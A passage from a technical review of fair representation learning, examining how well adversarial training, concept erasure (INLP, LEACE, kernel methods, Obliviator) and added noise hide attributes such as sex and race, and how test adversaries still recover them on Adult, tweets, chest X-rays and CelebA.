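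According to the instructions, both of those rows come from the code of Gupta and colleagues. Their own plots of the same kind of attack have a majority baseline of about 68%, so the plots must show plain accuracy. They also wrote that without preprocessing they could not predict the attribute at all from either method's representations. But 50.00% and 66.68% would not both indicate a complete failure to predict under either measure. The rows may use different measures, or the second attack may have used different settings.

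The main conclusion doesn't depend on the answer. If 84.58% is plain accuracy and the LAFTR attacker identified every man, men account for 67.4 points and women for the other 17.2. Women are 32.6% of the test set, so the attacker identified 53% of them, and its discrepancy is 53 points. If it missed some men, the discrepancy is larger. The same calculation gives at least 55 points for MaxEnt-ARL and 22 for adversarial forgetting. Sampling error on a test set of this size is about 4 points.

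For comparison, perfect income predictions on Adult have a demographic parity gap of nearly 20 points. A malicious user could more than double that gap with the LAFTR or MaxEnt-ARL representation, under either reading.

The improvement over the inside attack is less certain. If the accuracies are plain, LAFTR's inside discrepancy could be anywhere from 14 to 59 points, which overlaps with the range for the outside attack. The ranges for adversarial forgetting also overlap. Only MaxEnt-ARL shows a clear increase on both measures, since its inside discrepancy is at most 26 points.

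### Rescaling the representation

The attacks on MaxEnt-ARL and adversarial forgetting follow an experiment that Gupta and colleagues ran to resolve a contradiction. The papers that introduced the two methods had reported near-perfect invariance on Adult, meaning z carried almost no information about the attribute, with hardly any loss of accuracy. But Gupta's group couldn't get low demographic parity gaps from the same methods without losing much accuracy.

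The original claims were consistent with simple arithmetic, so refuting them required an attack. About 31% of men and 11% of women in the data earn over $50,000, so a classifier that accepts both groups at the same rate must be wrong about at least 6.5% of people. Ordinary classifiers on this dataset already make more mistakes than that.

Gupta's group trained a classifier with the same architecture as the training adversary to predict sex from the frozen representation, and it failed. They then standardized the representation by subtracting each component's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training set only. After this scaling, a classifier with the same architecture could predict sex. They repeated the test for both methods across a range of weights on the adversarial term, and they describe the information as obfuscated rather than removed.

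Standard scaling adds no information about anybody, and it doesn't even enlarge the adversary family. Let m be the vector of means and S the diagonal matrix of standard deviations. The first layer of a network that receives the scaled representation computes

$$W S^{-1}(z-m)+b \;=\; \big(WS^{-1}\big)\,z+\big(b-WS^{-1}m\big)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary first layer applied to the unscaled z, with different weights and a different constant. So for every network that succeeds on the scaled representation, there is a network of the same size that succeeds equally well without scaling, but training didn't find it.

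The result is therefore an optimization gap, although the table of attacks on the three encoders lists it as an attack from outside the family. If the MaxEnt-ARL figures are balanced accuracies, some member of the training family had a discrepancy of about 70 points, while the one that training found had a discrepancy of zero. The argument requires that the weights be free to grow. If the producer limits or heavily penalizes them, the family shrinks and may no longer include the rescaled network.

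### Why a small scale can defeat an adversary

Gradient descent can take a very long time to reach large weights. Suppose two thirds of people are men, every man has z = 0.01, and every woman has z = −0.01. A logistic regression with a large enough weight separates the men from the women perfectly, so Δ is 1 and the family gap is zero.

When trained from zero with steps of size 0.1, that logistic regression first learns its constant term and labels everyone a man, because most people are men. Its weight on z grows slowly because the gradient is proportional to z, and each increase has little effect because the prediction depends on the weight times z. Together, these effects make learning 10,000 times slower than if z took the values 1 and −1. The adversary needs about 140,000 steps before it labels any woman correctly, and until then its balanced accuracy is exactly 50%.

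After standard scaling, men are at 0.71 and women at −1.41, and a single step separates them. Adam's adaptive steps would help with the unscaled data, but at its usual step size of 0.001, Adam would still need about 55,000 steps.

Training can easily lead an encoder to such an arrangement, because shrinking the components that reveal sex makes the adversary's predictions less accurate, while the classifier can go on using the other components. This is only a likely explanation of what happened on Adult, but it fits the remark by Gupta's group that deterministic representations, which always give the same record the same z, are particularly prone to hidden bias. If the encoder in the example added normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, shrinking the difference between men and women to 0.02 would reduce the statistical distance to about 0.008, and no rescaling could increase it.

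Gupta's group tested whether batch normalization, which rescales a network's inputs to a standard size during training, would solve the problem for MaxEnt-ARL. Adding it to the training adversary, after both the input and the hidden layer, barely changed the results.

Scale may therefore not be the full explanation. The training adversary also faces an encoder that keeps changing, whereas the test adversary attacks a fixed one, so the training adversary might have failed to keep up even with well-scaled inputs. But batch normalization may not have fully corrected the scale, because it adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero (0.00001 by default in PyTorch). A component with a standard deviation of 0.0001 would end up with a standard deviation of about 0.03 instead of 1, and would remain hard to learn from. Standard scaling adds no such constant. The experiment doesn't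 distinguish between these explanations.

### What the larger network shows about LAFTR

The rise from 72% to 85% may well be due to a family gap, because the attacker had a thousand times as many parameters as the training adversary. With eight hidden units, the training adversary could represent only simple boundaries, and the encoder had been trained to defeat exactly those.

But the attack doesn't prove this, because large networks are often easier to train than small ones, so an 8-unit network that scores 85% might exist even though training never found it. Showing an optimization gap requires only one better member of the family, such as the one the rescaling formula gives, while showing a family gap requires proving that no member does better, which is itself a hard optimization problem for neural networks.

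A producer can narrow the question down, for example by training many 8-unit networks to imitate the large network's probabilities, which give more information per person than the labels "man" and "woman". If any of them comes close to 85%, the gap came mostly from optimization. If hundreds of attempts with different seeds and scalings all stay near 72%, the limits of the 8-unit family are a more plausible explanation, though not a proven one.

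The distinction affects what the producer should do next. For MaxEnt-ARL, enlarging the training adversary would take extra compute and may be unnecessary, because a network of the original size could already have found the leak. For LAFTR, further training of the same small network might not help.

The estimation gap hardly affects these attacks, because memorizing training records wouldn't help an adversary on the 15,000 people in the test set.

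### Users who only want to predict income

These attackers all tried to recover sex. Gupta and colleagues also tested the case of users who want to predict income and have no interest in a person's sex. They gave every method a representation of eight numbers and an encoder of similar complexity, then trained five kinds of income classifier on the scaled output. For each representation, they recorded the average accuracy over five runs and the largest demographic parity gap, since a producer should worry about the worst case.

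They summarized each method by the area over its parity–accuracy curve. The area is high if users can get good accuracy at every permitted gap, and its maximum is 1. It excludes representations whose gap is larger than that of the true labels. The results for three of the classifiers on Adult are below.

| Method | Adversary in training | Logistic regression | Network with two hidden layers | Random forest |
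|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCRL | No | 0.309 | 0.246 | 0.303 |
| CVIB | No | 0.192 | 0.105 | 0.166 |
| MIFR | Partly | 0.221 | 0.189 | 0.231 |
| LAFTR | Yes | 0.235 | 0.105 | 0.089 |
| MaxEnt-ARL | Yes | 0.180 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| Adversarial forgetting | Yes | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.025 |

Gupta's group proposed FCRL, which limits an upper bound on the information about sex and uses no adversary. CVIB, which Moyer and colleagues published in 2018, also uses no adversary. MIFR combines an adversary with an information penalty.

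LAFTR ranks second if users run logistic regression and fifth if they run random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Switching from logistic regression to random forests lowers LAFTR's score by 62%, MaxEnt-ARL's by 39% and adversarial forgetting's by 73%. The other three methods lose at most 14%, and MIFR improves slightly. A producer who checked a LAFTR representation with logistic regression alone would have been badly misled about it.

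The methods differ less clearly when the classifier is a network with two hidden layers. CVIB, which trains without an adversary, loses 45% of its score there, nearly as much as LAFTR. The area also mixes accuracy with fairness, so a lower score doesn't always mean that the classifier found more information about sex. The developers of the winning method also ran the comparison themselves. Still, the random forest results are what one would expect if training had hidden information from a particular kind of model.

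Gupta's group ran the same comparison on Heritage Health, the insurance records that Madras's group had also used, with age in nine groups as the sensitive attribute. The score for adversarial forgetting fell from 0.173 with logistic regression to 0.067 with a random forest. MaxEnt-ARL scored 0.015 with the random forest and 0 with every other classifier. A score of 0 means that practically no setting of the method gave users both a smaller gap than the true labels have and higher accuracy than always predicting the most common answer.

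### Larger gaps than with no fairness training

Some adversarial representations even led to larger demographic parity gaps than Gupta and colleagues measured for a network trained on the raw data with no fairness constraint. An encoder can't add information about sex that the raw data lack, but the parity gap also depends on how a classifier uses its information. An encoder that discards the wrong details can make sex more useful to the classifier.

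For example, suppose a dataset contains 200 men and 100 women, and half of each group work in a well-paid industry. The only high earners are 60 of the 100 men and 10 of the 50 women in that industry, and the raw data contain enough detail to predict income perfectly. The table shows what an accuracy-maximizing classifier does with three versions of the data.

| What the classifier can use | Men accepted | Women accepted | Parity gap |
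|---|---|---|---|
| All the details | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Industry only | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Industry and sex | 50% | 0% | 50 points |

If the classifier can recover only industry, it rejects everybody, because only 70 of the 150 people in the industry are high earners. If it can also recover sex, it accepts all the men in the industry, 60% of whom are high earners, and none of the women. The encoder has removed the details that would have identified the ten high-earning women, but not sex. The gap in acceptance rates between men and women is therefore two and a half times as large as with the original data.

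This is worse for the producer than an attempt that has no effect. Even without malicious intent, a user who trusts the representation, scales its columns as usual and trains a classifier for accuracy could end up with a less equal result than if the producer had published the raw records.

### Attacks that rescaling would miss

Standard scaling treats each component separately, so it is not a complete test. Suppose z₁ is a random number t, independent of sex and with a standard deviation of 1, and z₂ is t + 0.001 for men and t − 0.001 for women. Both components already have a standard deviation of about 1, so scaling changes almost nothing, but the sign of z₂ − z₁ reveals everyone's sex.

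A logistic regression could separate the groups with large weights of opposite sign on the two components, but gradient descent would find them very slowly, for the same reason as before. A random forest doesn't help either. Its trees split on one component at a time, so rescaling the components doesn't affect them, but they would need thousands of narrow intervals to follow such a fine diagonal boundary.

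Whitening exposes the difference by rotating z so that its components are uncorrelated and then scaling each to a standard deviation of 1. In the example, one of the new components is almost exactly z₂ − z₁, scaled up enough to put men and women far apart. Like scaling, whitening is a linear change that a first layer can absorb, so success after it also shows an optimization gap. Adding it to a test takes almost no extra work.

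The attacks on Adult used small and medium-sized networks, and the income classifiers also included support vector machines and random forests. None of them used a pretrained tabular model of the kind that Kenfack and colleagues trained for fairness in 2026. Such a model could also serve as a test adversary. The producer would supply encoded records labeled by sex, and the model would predict the sex for new records without retraining. This would remove the need to choose learning rates and stopping times, which can make a test adversary fail. Accurate predictions would give a lower bound on Δ, as they would with any other adversary. A weak result would still need checking against other adversaries, because the ordinary tables used for pretraining may not have included columns arranged to hide an attribute.

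## Recovering the attribute from text and image representations

Neural networks trained on tweets or chest X-rays often encode the author's race or the patient's sex, even though the inputs have no explicit field for either. Adversarial training has had as much trouble removing these attributes as it had with sex in the Adult data.

### Attributes that no task asked for

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks on two tasks with no obvious connection to who wrote a tweet. One was to predict whether the emojis deleted from a tweet were happy or sad. The other was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user, once any mentions had been deleted.

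The race labels came from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets, whose compilers had estimated each author's race from location and wording. Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets with a confidence above 80%, so "race" here means writing in African-American or Standard American English. The labels for gender and age (under 35, or 35 and over) came from 436 Twitter users whose details annotators had looked up. Each attribute had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets, split evenly between its two groups, so guessing scores 50% and plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

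The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a tweet word by word and outputs a list of 300 numbers. When the encoders were trained without an adversary, a test adversary recovered race with 64.5% accuracy from the sentiment encoder's output and 71.5% from the mention encoder's. A network trained from the start to predict race reached 83.9%.

DeepMoji, a published encoder already in use, leaked more. Its makers had trained it on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis suited a sentence. Test adversaries recovered race from its output with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age with 67.1%. In 2020 Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov named this phenomenon overlearning. In one of their examples, a network trained to classify faces by gender also learned to recognize race.

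### A training adversary at chance

Elazar and Goldberg then added an adversary behind a gradient reversal layer. It had one hidden layer of 300 units, and its accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data, it guessed race from the sentiment encoder's output with 49.0% accuracy, which looked like success. But when they froze the encoder and trained a test adversary with the same architecture on the same tweets, it reached 56.0%. The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results:

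| Task and attribute | Recovery with no adversary in training | Training adversary's distance from 50% | Recovery after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 1.0 | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 3.9 | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 0.5 | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 0.4 | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the race information that the test adversary could use on the sentiment task, but hardly any of the gender information. The test adversary's 63.1% accuracy for race on the mention task means that a user could build a classifier with a demographic parity gap of 26 points.

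The test adversary had an advantage because its encoder was fixed, whereas the encoder kept changing while the training adversary learned. A difference in adversary family can't explain these results, because both adversaries came from the same family. Recovering the attribute also didn't require rescaling the representation, which Gupta's group had done on tabular data.

Elazar and Goldberg also checked whether the encoder had overfitted. They trained test adversaries on 90% of the training tweets and scored them on the other 10%. These adversaries recovered race on the mention task with 64.3% accuracy, so the encoder's representations still contained information about race even for tweets it had trained on.

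Race can also be easy to recover for a few people even when average accuracy is only 56%. The two researchers repeated the sentiment experiment with ten seeds and trained ten test adversaries. At least nine of the ten agreed on 946 tweets, and their shared prediction was correct for 776 (82%). Many of these tweets contained dialect spellings such as "Naw". Their words were also rarer than those in tweets on which the test adversaries split evenly, perhaps because the encoder had seen each rare word too few times to neutralize it.

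### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the training adversary by giving it more hidden units (up to 8,000), varying its weight in the objective (from 0.5 to 5), and training several adversaries at once. The table shows how accurately test adversaries then recovered each attribute. The race results are from the sentiment task, and the gender and age results are from the mention task.

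| Training adversary | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One with 300 units and weight 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Best of the larger sizes | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Worst of the larger sizes | 58.1% | 58.9% | 60.2% |
| Best of the other weights | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Sampling error on 10,000 tweets is about one point, and changing the seed adds more variation, so small differences in this table mean little. Still, no setting brought all three attributes close to 50%. The best adversary size was 8,000 units for gender and 500 for age. With 5,000 units, age was slightly easier to recover than with no adversary.

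Stronger adversaries also made the main task harder to learn. At weight 5, the sentiment classifier never got above 50%. With five adversaries it stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten it learned nothing. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and that producers should check it with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data.

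### Whether the leak carries over to new data

They ran one such check themselves. With 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, the test adversary recovered race from the sentiment encoder with 59.7% accuracy, up from the original 56.0%.

A year later, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, reached a less alarming conclusion about the mention task. The original test adversaries had been scored on held-out data from the collection they were trained on. They did poorly on new samples, whether from the same domain or a different one. The group concluded that the adversaries had relied on correlations specific to one collection of tweets.

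The gender and age data could easily produce such correlations. They contain up to 1,000 tweets from each of only 436 people, and the 2018 paper doesn't mention keeping each person's tweets on one side of the split. If the same people appear on both sides, a test adversary can beat 50% by learning what particular men and women tweet about, but it would then fail on tweets from people it hasn't seen.

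The two findings are compatible, since the successful check used race and sentiment while the re-examination concerned mention detection. But the re-examination weakens the 2018 mention detection figures as evidence about Twitter users in general, because a held-out score gives a lower bound on Δ only for the population that the test tweets represent.

The re-examination doesn't show that adversarial training worked, however. Barrett and colleagues found that test adversaries trained against the ordinary encoder, with no adversarial training, also failed to generalize, so the failure came at least partly from the attack or the data. A malicious user with labeled examples from the new population could also train a new adversary on them instead of reusing an old one.

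Recent results on images are harder to attribute to a small sample. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on more than 100,000 chest X-rays to diagnose edema (fluid in the lungs) or an enlarged heart, using Ganin's gradient-reversal method to hide the patient's sex. They report recovery as AUROC, the probability that a test adversary ranks a random man above a random woman, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recovery was about 0.98 without an adversary in training and about 0.95 with one. Sex remained recoverable across the eight adversary weights and five seeds they tried.

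An AUROC can be converted into a lower bound on Δ. If a test adversary has an AUROC of A, some cutoff on its scores must give a discrepancy of at least

$$1-\sqrt{2(1-A)}$$

which is 0.68 when A is 0.95. A user could therefore build a classifier from these representations with a demographic parity gap of at least 68 points, apart from sampling error.

### Erasing what a linear adversary can use

Another approach, usually called concept erasure, leaves the encoder unchanged and edits its output. The early methods target only linear adversaries.

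Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from z. If the classifier's weights are w, the method deletes the component of z along w:

$$z\;\leftarrow\;z-\frac{w\cdot z}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

That classifier now gives everyone the same score. A new linear classifier may still predict the attribute from another direction, so the method trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats until new classifiers do no better than chance.

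LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs no iteration. For a binary attribute, it is enough to make the average of z the same in both groups, and LEACE computes the linear edit that does so with the smallest average squared change to z. To see why equal averages suffice, suppose a linear adversary gives each person the score s = w·z + b. Its cross-entropy loss is convex in s, so by Jensen's inequality

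$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(s,a)\mid a\big]\;\ge\;\ell\big(\mathbb{E}[s\mid a],\,a\big)$$

If both groups have the same average z, they also have the same average score. Giving everyone that score does at least as well, so the adversary gains nothing by using z.

LEACE's guarantee covers every linear adversary and requires no adversarial training, so it doesn't depend on how well an optimizer works. But it applies to the adversary's loss, not its accuracy. In the XOR example, the group averages are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing, and a straight line would still identify the group with 75% balanced accuracy.

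Nonlinear adversaries can do much better still. Suppose one component of z is normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 among women and 3 among men. An adversary that predicts "man" whenever the value is more than 1.57 from zero has a balanced accuracy of 74%.

On the chest X-rays, LEACE made no visible difference to how well nonlinear test adversaries recovered the attribute. Parikh and colleagues measured recovery of 0.96 both before and after applying LEACE to an edema model. They used a single training seed for this comparison and caution that it doesn't show that the methods they tried fail in general.

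### Kernels protect against their own adversaries

Adding nonlinear features before erasing extends linear erasure beyond group averages. If the features include z² as well as z, linear erasure equalizes both the averages and the spread of the two groups. A kernel is a function that lets a method use a very long, even infinite, list of such features without writing it out.

In 2022 Ravfogel, Francisco Vargas and colleagues trained a linear erasure method in the feature space of a chosen kernel. They could stop adversaries that used that kernel from predicting the attribute, but the protection did not transfer to other nonlinear adversaries. They described complete nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

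Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that erasing an attribute in a kernel's feature space stops only adversaries that are linear in the kernel's features. An adversary that combines those features nonlinearly can still recover the attribute, unless the features are roughly normally distributed.

For example, suppose every woman has z = 1 or z = −1 with equal probability, and men's values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Both z and z² have the same averages in the two groups, so an adversary that is linear in z and z² can't reduce its loss below that of a constant guess. But the test z² = 1 identifies every woman and has zero probability of selecting a man, so Δ is 1. An eraser that also used z⁴ would detect this difference, since z⁴ averages 1 for women and 3 for men, but it would miss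 the difference between some other pair of distributions.

In recent X-ray experiments, Parikh and colleagues passed the representation through random Fourier features, a standard approximation to a kernel, and then applied LEACE. The AUROC for recovering sex fell to nearly 0.5 with linear test adversaries but was still between 0.83 and 0.91 with nonlinear ones.

### Erasing nonlinear dependence

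Obliviator, the method that Akbari and colleagues propose, measures dependence on the edited representation itself. Its measure is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which for n people is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH)$$

K lists how similar each pair of people's representations are, L does the same for their sensitive attributes, and H subtracts the averages. The criterion sums squared covariances between functions of z and functions of the attribute. With a suitable kernel, its population value is zero only if z and the attribute are independent, in which case Δ is also zero.

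The method alternates between two steps. First it trains a small encoder to produce an output that has low HSIC with the attribute and high HSIC with the original representation and, if available, the task label. Then it solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the output that have no covariance with the attribute but keep as much of the other information as possible. These functions become the input to the next encoder. Because there is no adversary, training can't cycle between encoder and adversary, although each encoder's problem is still non-convex.

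Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on short biographies labeled by profession and gender and on two sets of tweets labeled by race. With representations from a BERT language model fine-tuned for each task, the best earlier method still let the attribute be predicted 12 to 14 points more accurately than the baseline of always guessing the larger group. Obliviator reduced that accuracy to about the baseline on all three datasets.

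The drop in task accuracy depended heavily on how closely the task and the attribute were related. The table below gives sentiment accuracy, in percent, for DeepMoji representations of tweets. Each column shows the share of happy tweets written in African-American English, and sad tweets have the complementary share.

| Race recovery allowed | 50% share | 60% share | 70% share | 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
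| No erasure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| 75% | 75.3 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| 65% | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| 55% | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

When race and sentiment are unrelated, reducing race recovery to 55% lowers accuracy by less than one point. At the 80% share, the same reduction lowers accuracy by nearly 15 points. In that sample, guessing the author's race from a tweet's sentiment is correct 80% of the time, so erasing race also means erasing most of the sentiment. Akbari and colleagues add that a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of the dependence in the wider population, which makes a good solution harder to find.

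Obliviator also took longest to remove the last traces of gender. On the biographies, with BERT's original representations and no task labels, it took 22 seconds to cut gender recovery from 99.4% to 70%, but 324 seconds to get from 60% to chance. Erasure reduced accuracy less when the representations came from better language models. With representations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and task labels available, complete erasure only mildly reduced accuracy in predicting professions.

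An independent test supports the claim about erasure but shows a larger loss in diagnostic performance. In the single-seed X-ray comparison, Obliviator was among the few methods that brought sex recovery close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.51. The AUROC for diagnosing edema fell from 0.84 to about 0.75, a loss of roughly a quarter of the original representation's advantage over guessing.

These results still depend on the test adversaries used, and one of Akbari's trials shows that this choice can be badly misleading. In a simplified version of the method with a single encoder and no second step, neural test adversaries did no better than chance at recovering the attribute. A support vector machine, which classifies each new case by comparing it with training examples, recovered it from the same representation with about 80% accuracy. When the researchers used the eigenvalue step to reduce the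 number of dimensions, the neural adversaries caught up with the support vector machine. They had failed earlier because they were hard to train, and a producer who relied on them alone would have published a representation that revealed the attribute.

For the final method, Akbari and colleagues report the best result from ten attacks, three by neural networks and seven by support vector machines. Deeper networks and random forests did no better. This is a much stronger test than a single small network, but even with HSIC, the best result is not an upper bound on how well other attackers could recover the attribute. The method estimates HSIC from a finite sample and an approximate kernel, and the researchers say a theoretical guarantee is still an open problem.

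### Noise in an image representation

*FairNVT*, by Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), hides the attribute in images by adding noise. It starts from a frozen vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Two sets of small trainable layers each produce an embedding of 768 numbers. One set is trained on the task, such as detecting whether a face is smiling, and the other on the sensitive attribute.

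If the sensitive embedding is longer than C, the method shortens it to length C. Each time the model is used, the method adds new normal noise with standard deviation σC to every component of this embedding, joins the result to the task embedding, and passes both to the classifier. Further terms in the training objective push the two embeddings apart and penalize the demographic parity gap.

Tang and colleagues trained test adversaries to recover gender from celebrity photographs in CelebA. The adversaries reached 99.0% on the sensitive embedding before noise was added and 51.7% afterward. On the joined embedding, the standard test adversary reached 52.1%, while one with 3 hidden layers reached 52.2% and one with 10 reached 52.4%. They interpret the small increase as a sign that gender remains hard to predict even for stronger attackers.

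But the joined embedding contains the task embedding unchanged, and a test adversary recovered gender from that part alone with 68.3% accuracy. (This figure is from the paper's table; the text gives about 80%.) Any of the three networks could have matched 68.3% with its weights on the noisy half set to zero. So the 52% result is an optimization failure and understates what a user could recover. Always guessing the more common gender, which makes up about 57% of the photographs, would score higher. Adding hidden layers didn't help because the input still included 768 columns of noise, which a user could delete.

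The noise does protect the sensitive half. After shortening, two people's embeddings are at most 2C apart. The reported results match a noise level of σ = 5, so averaging k independent draws leaves noise with a standard deviation of 5C/√k. The balanced accuracy of any adversary on the sensitive half is therefore at most Φ(√k/5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this limit with the balanced accuracy that Tang and colleagues measured on the joined embedding.

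| Draws averaged | Limit for the noised half alone | Measured on the joined embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| 50 | 92.1% | 92.3% |

Averaging 5 draws raised the plain accuracy of recovering the attribute from 52.1% to 63.6%, and averaging 50 raised it to 92.5%. The last measurement can slightly exceed the limit because the joined embedding also includes the task half.

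If a service adds new noise to every request, a user can submit the same photograph 50 times and average the resulting embeddings to recover most of what the noise was hiding. The service could prevent this by storing one noised embedding per photograph and always returning it, but users could still recover gender from the task half.

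## Changing the adversary or its objective

Many proposed fixes keep an adversary but change its size, the number of adversaries, how the weights are computed, or the score the adversary maximizes. None closes all three gaps (family, optimization and estimation) between an adversary's measured score and Δ.

### Larger, retrained and multiple adversaries

A larger adversary narrows the family gap, but it makes the estimation gap harder to control and may fail to keep up with the encoder. Elazar and Goldberg's adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units still left race, gender and age recoverable from tweets. Restarting the adversary from random weights every few passes can free one that is stuck, but this helps only with the optimization gap. The restarted adversary also gives the encoder little useful signal until it has relearned the task.

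An ensemble method trains several adversaries at once and averages their losses. If the adversaries all come from the same family, the family gap does not change. On the XOR points, for example, three logistic regressions would each predict 1/2 for everyone. An ensemble can narrow the optimization gap, but only if its members fail in different ways.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, found that members with different starting weights tend to learn much the same thing. They added a penalty to make the members differ:

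$$\sum_{i\neq j}\lVert H_i^{\top}H_j\rVert_F^2$$

Here H_i lists the hidden-layer outputs of adversary i, with one row per tweet. The penalty is zero when every hidden feature of one adversary is orthogonal to every hidden feature of the others.

They tested this on tweets labeled by sentiment and by race, again judged from dialect. In the training data, 80% of tweets in African-American English were happy and 80% of those in Standard American English were sad, while the test data were balanced. The encoder was a frozen DeepMoji model followed by two trainable layers. The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent. The two gaps are the differences between the groups in true positive and true negative rates, which together measure equalized odds.

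| Adversaries in training | Sentiment accuracy | True positive gap | True negative gap | Race recovery from the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6 |
| One | 74.3 | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3 |
| Three, without the penalty | 74.1 | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3 |
| Three, with the penalty | 74.5 | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5 |

The penalty made the sentiment classifier fairer and cut the standard deviation of the true positive gap from 3.5 points to 1.8. But it did almost nothing to hide race, and someone could still use the hidden layer to build a classifier with a demographic parity gap of 69 points.

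The test adversary in the last column was a linear support vector machine. The training adversaries had two hidden layers of 256 units, which is enough to approximate a linear classifier closely. Their family therefore contained much better adversaries than training found, so most of this leak is an optimization gap. The learning rates may have contributed. The adversaries' rate was a tenth of the main model's, but Ha's theorem requires an adversary that moves much faster than the encoder. Han and colleagues partly blame the frozen encoder, although the trainable layers after it could still have removed the information.

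They report that five or eight adversaries require more computation without improving the results much. The layer sizes they give imply that each adversary has about 143,000 parameters and that the trainable part of the main model has about 780,000. Three adversaries therefore increase the number of trained parameters by about 55%, and eight would more than double it.

### Adversaries with an exact solution

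Another way to deal with the optimization gap is to choose an adversary whose best weights can be computed from a formula. In the earlier section's game, θφ with quadratic penalties of 0.05 on each player, the adversary's best reply to θ is φ = 10θ. Substituting it leaves the encoder to minimize 5.05θ², a convex quadratic. One step of size 0.1 takes θ from 1 to −0.01, nearly as close to the solution as simultaneous training got in 1,000 steps.

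Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021), in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, do the same with a kernel ridge regression, which predicts the attribute from a weighted sum of similarities to the people in the batch. For n people, let ã be the list of their attributes minus the average, and K̃ the matrix of similarities between their representations, also centered. The adversary picks one coefficient per person, collected in c, to minimize its squared error plus a penalty of strength ρ:

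$$\min_{c}\;\frac1n\lVert\tilde a-\tilde K c\rVert^2+\rho\lVert c\rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

$$c=(\tilde K^2+n\rho I)^{-1}\tilde K\tilde a$$

and substituting this back gives the adversary's lowest possible loss:

$$J=\rho\,\tilde a^{\top}(\tilde K^2+n\rho I)^{-1}\tilde a$$

J depends only on the encoder, through K̃, so the training program can differentiate it directly. There is no adversary to update, so training avoids the lag and cycling that updating one can cause. The encoder's optimization problem is still non-convex. Computing J takes on the order of n³ operations, which is too many for a whole dataset, so the method computes it for each batch.

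An earlier paper, *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019), also solves the encoder's side exactly. Its encoder, classifier and adversary are all linear. The game is still non-convex, but its global solution comes from the eigenvectors of a single matrix. The method keeps only the directions that help predict the label more than they reveal the attribute. A kernel version applies the same solution to nonlinear features of the data, with the adversary still linear in z.

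In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) make the game solvable in a different way. Their eraser deletes one direction in the kernel's feature space. They relax the set of allowed deletions to a convex one, which makes the game convex-concave. They also approximate the kernel with a limited number of features, because the exact version becomes impractical beyond a few hundred examples. They found that a kernel adversary could recover gender with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure.

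### What ridge regression cannot see

The exact solution removes the optimization gap on each batch but leaves the family gap. With a linear kernel, ridge regression detects only differences between the groups' averages. Those averages are equal on the XOR points, so J is at its maximum even though Δ is 1.

A Gaussian kernel can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, but the penalty makes fine-scale differences hard to detect. Suppose a batch has 50 men and 50 women, and the encoder puts all the men at an angle of 0.01 radians on the unit circle and all the women at −0.01. With the kernel width of 1 and the penalty of 0.0001 that Sadeghi and colleagues used in 2021, J is only 1% below its maximum. The encoder would therefore gain almost nothing by merging the groups, yet a user who standardized the columns could separate them immediately. Sadeghi and colleagues scale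 every representation to length 1, which stops an encoder from shrinking the whole vector but doesn't prevent this arrangement.

An adversary trained with squared error can also miss information when the attribute has more than two values. Suppose people are young, middle-aged or old, coded 1, 2 and 3, with as many young as old. If z is 0 for the middle-aged and 1 for everyone else, the average code is 2 for both values of z, so the adversary learns nothing from z even though z identifies every middle-aged person. Giving each age group its own yes-or-no column avoids this.

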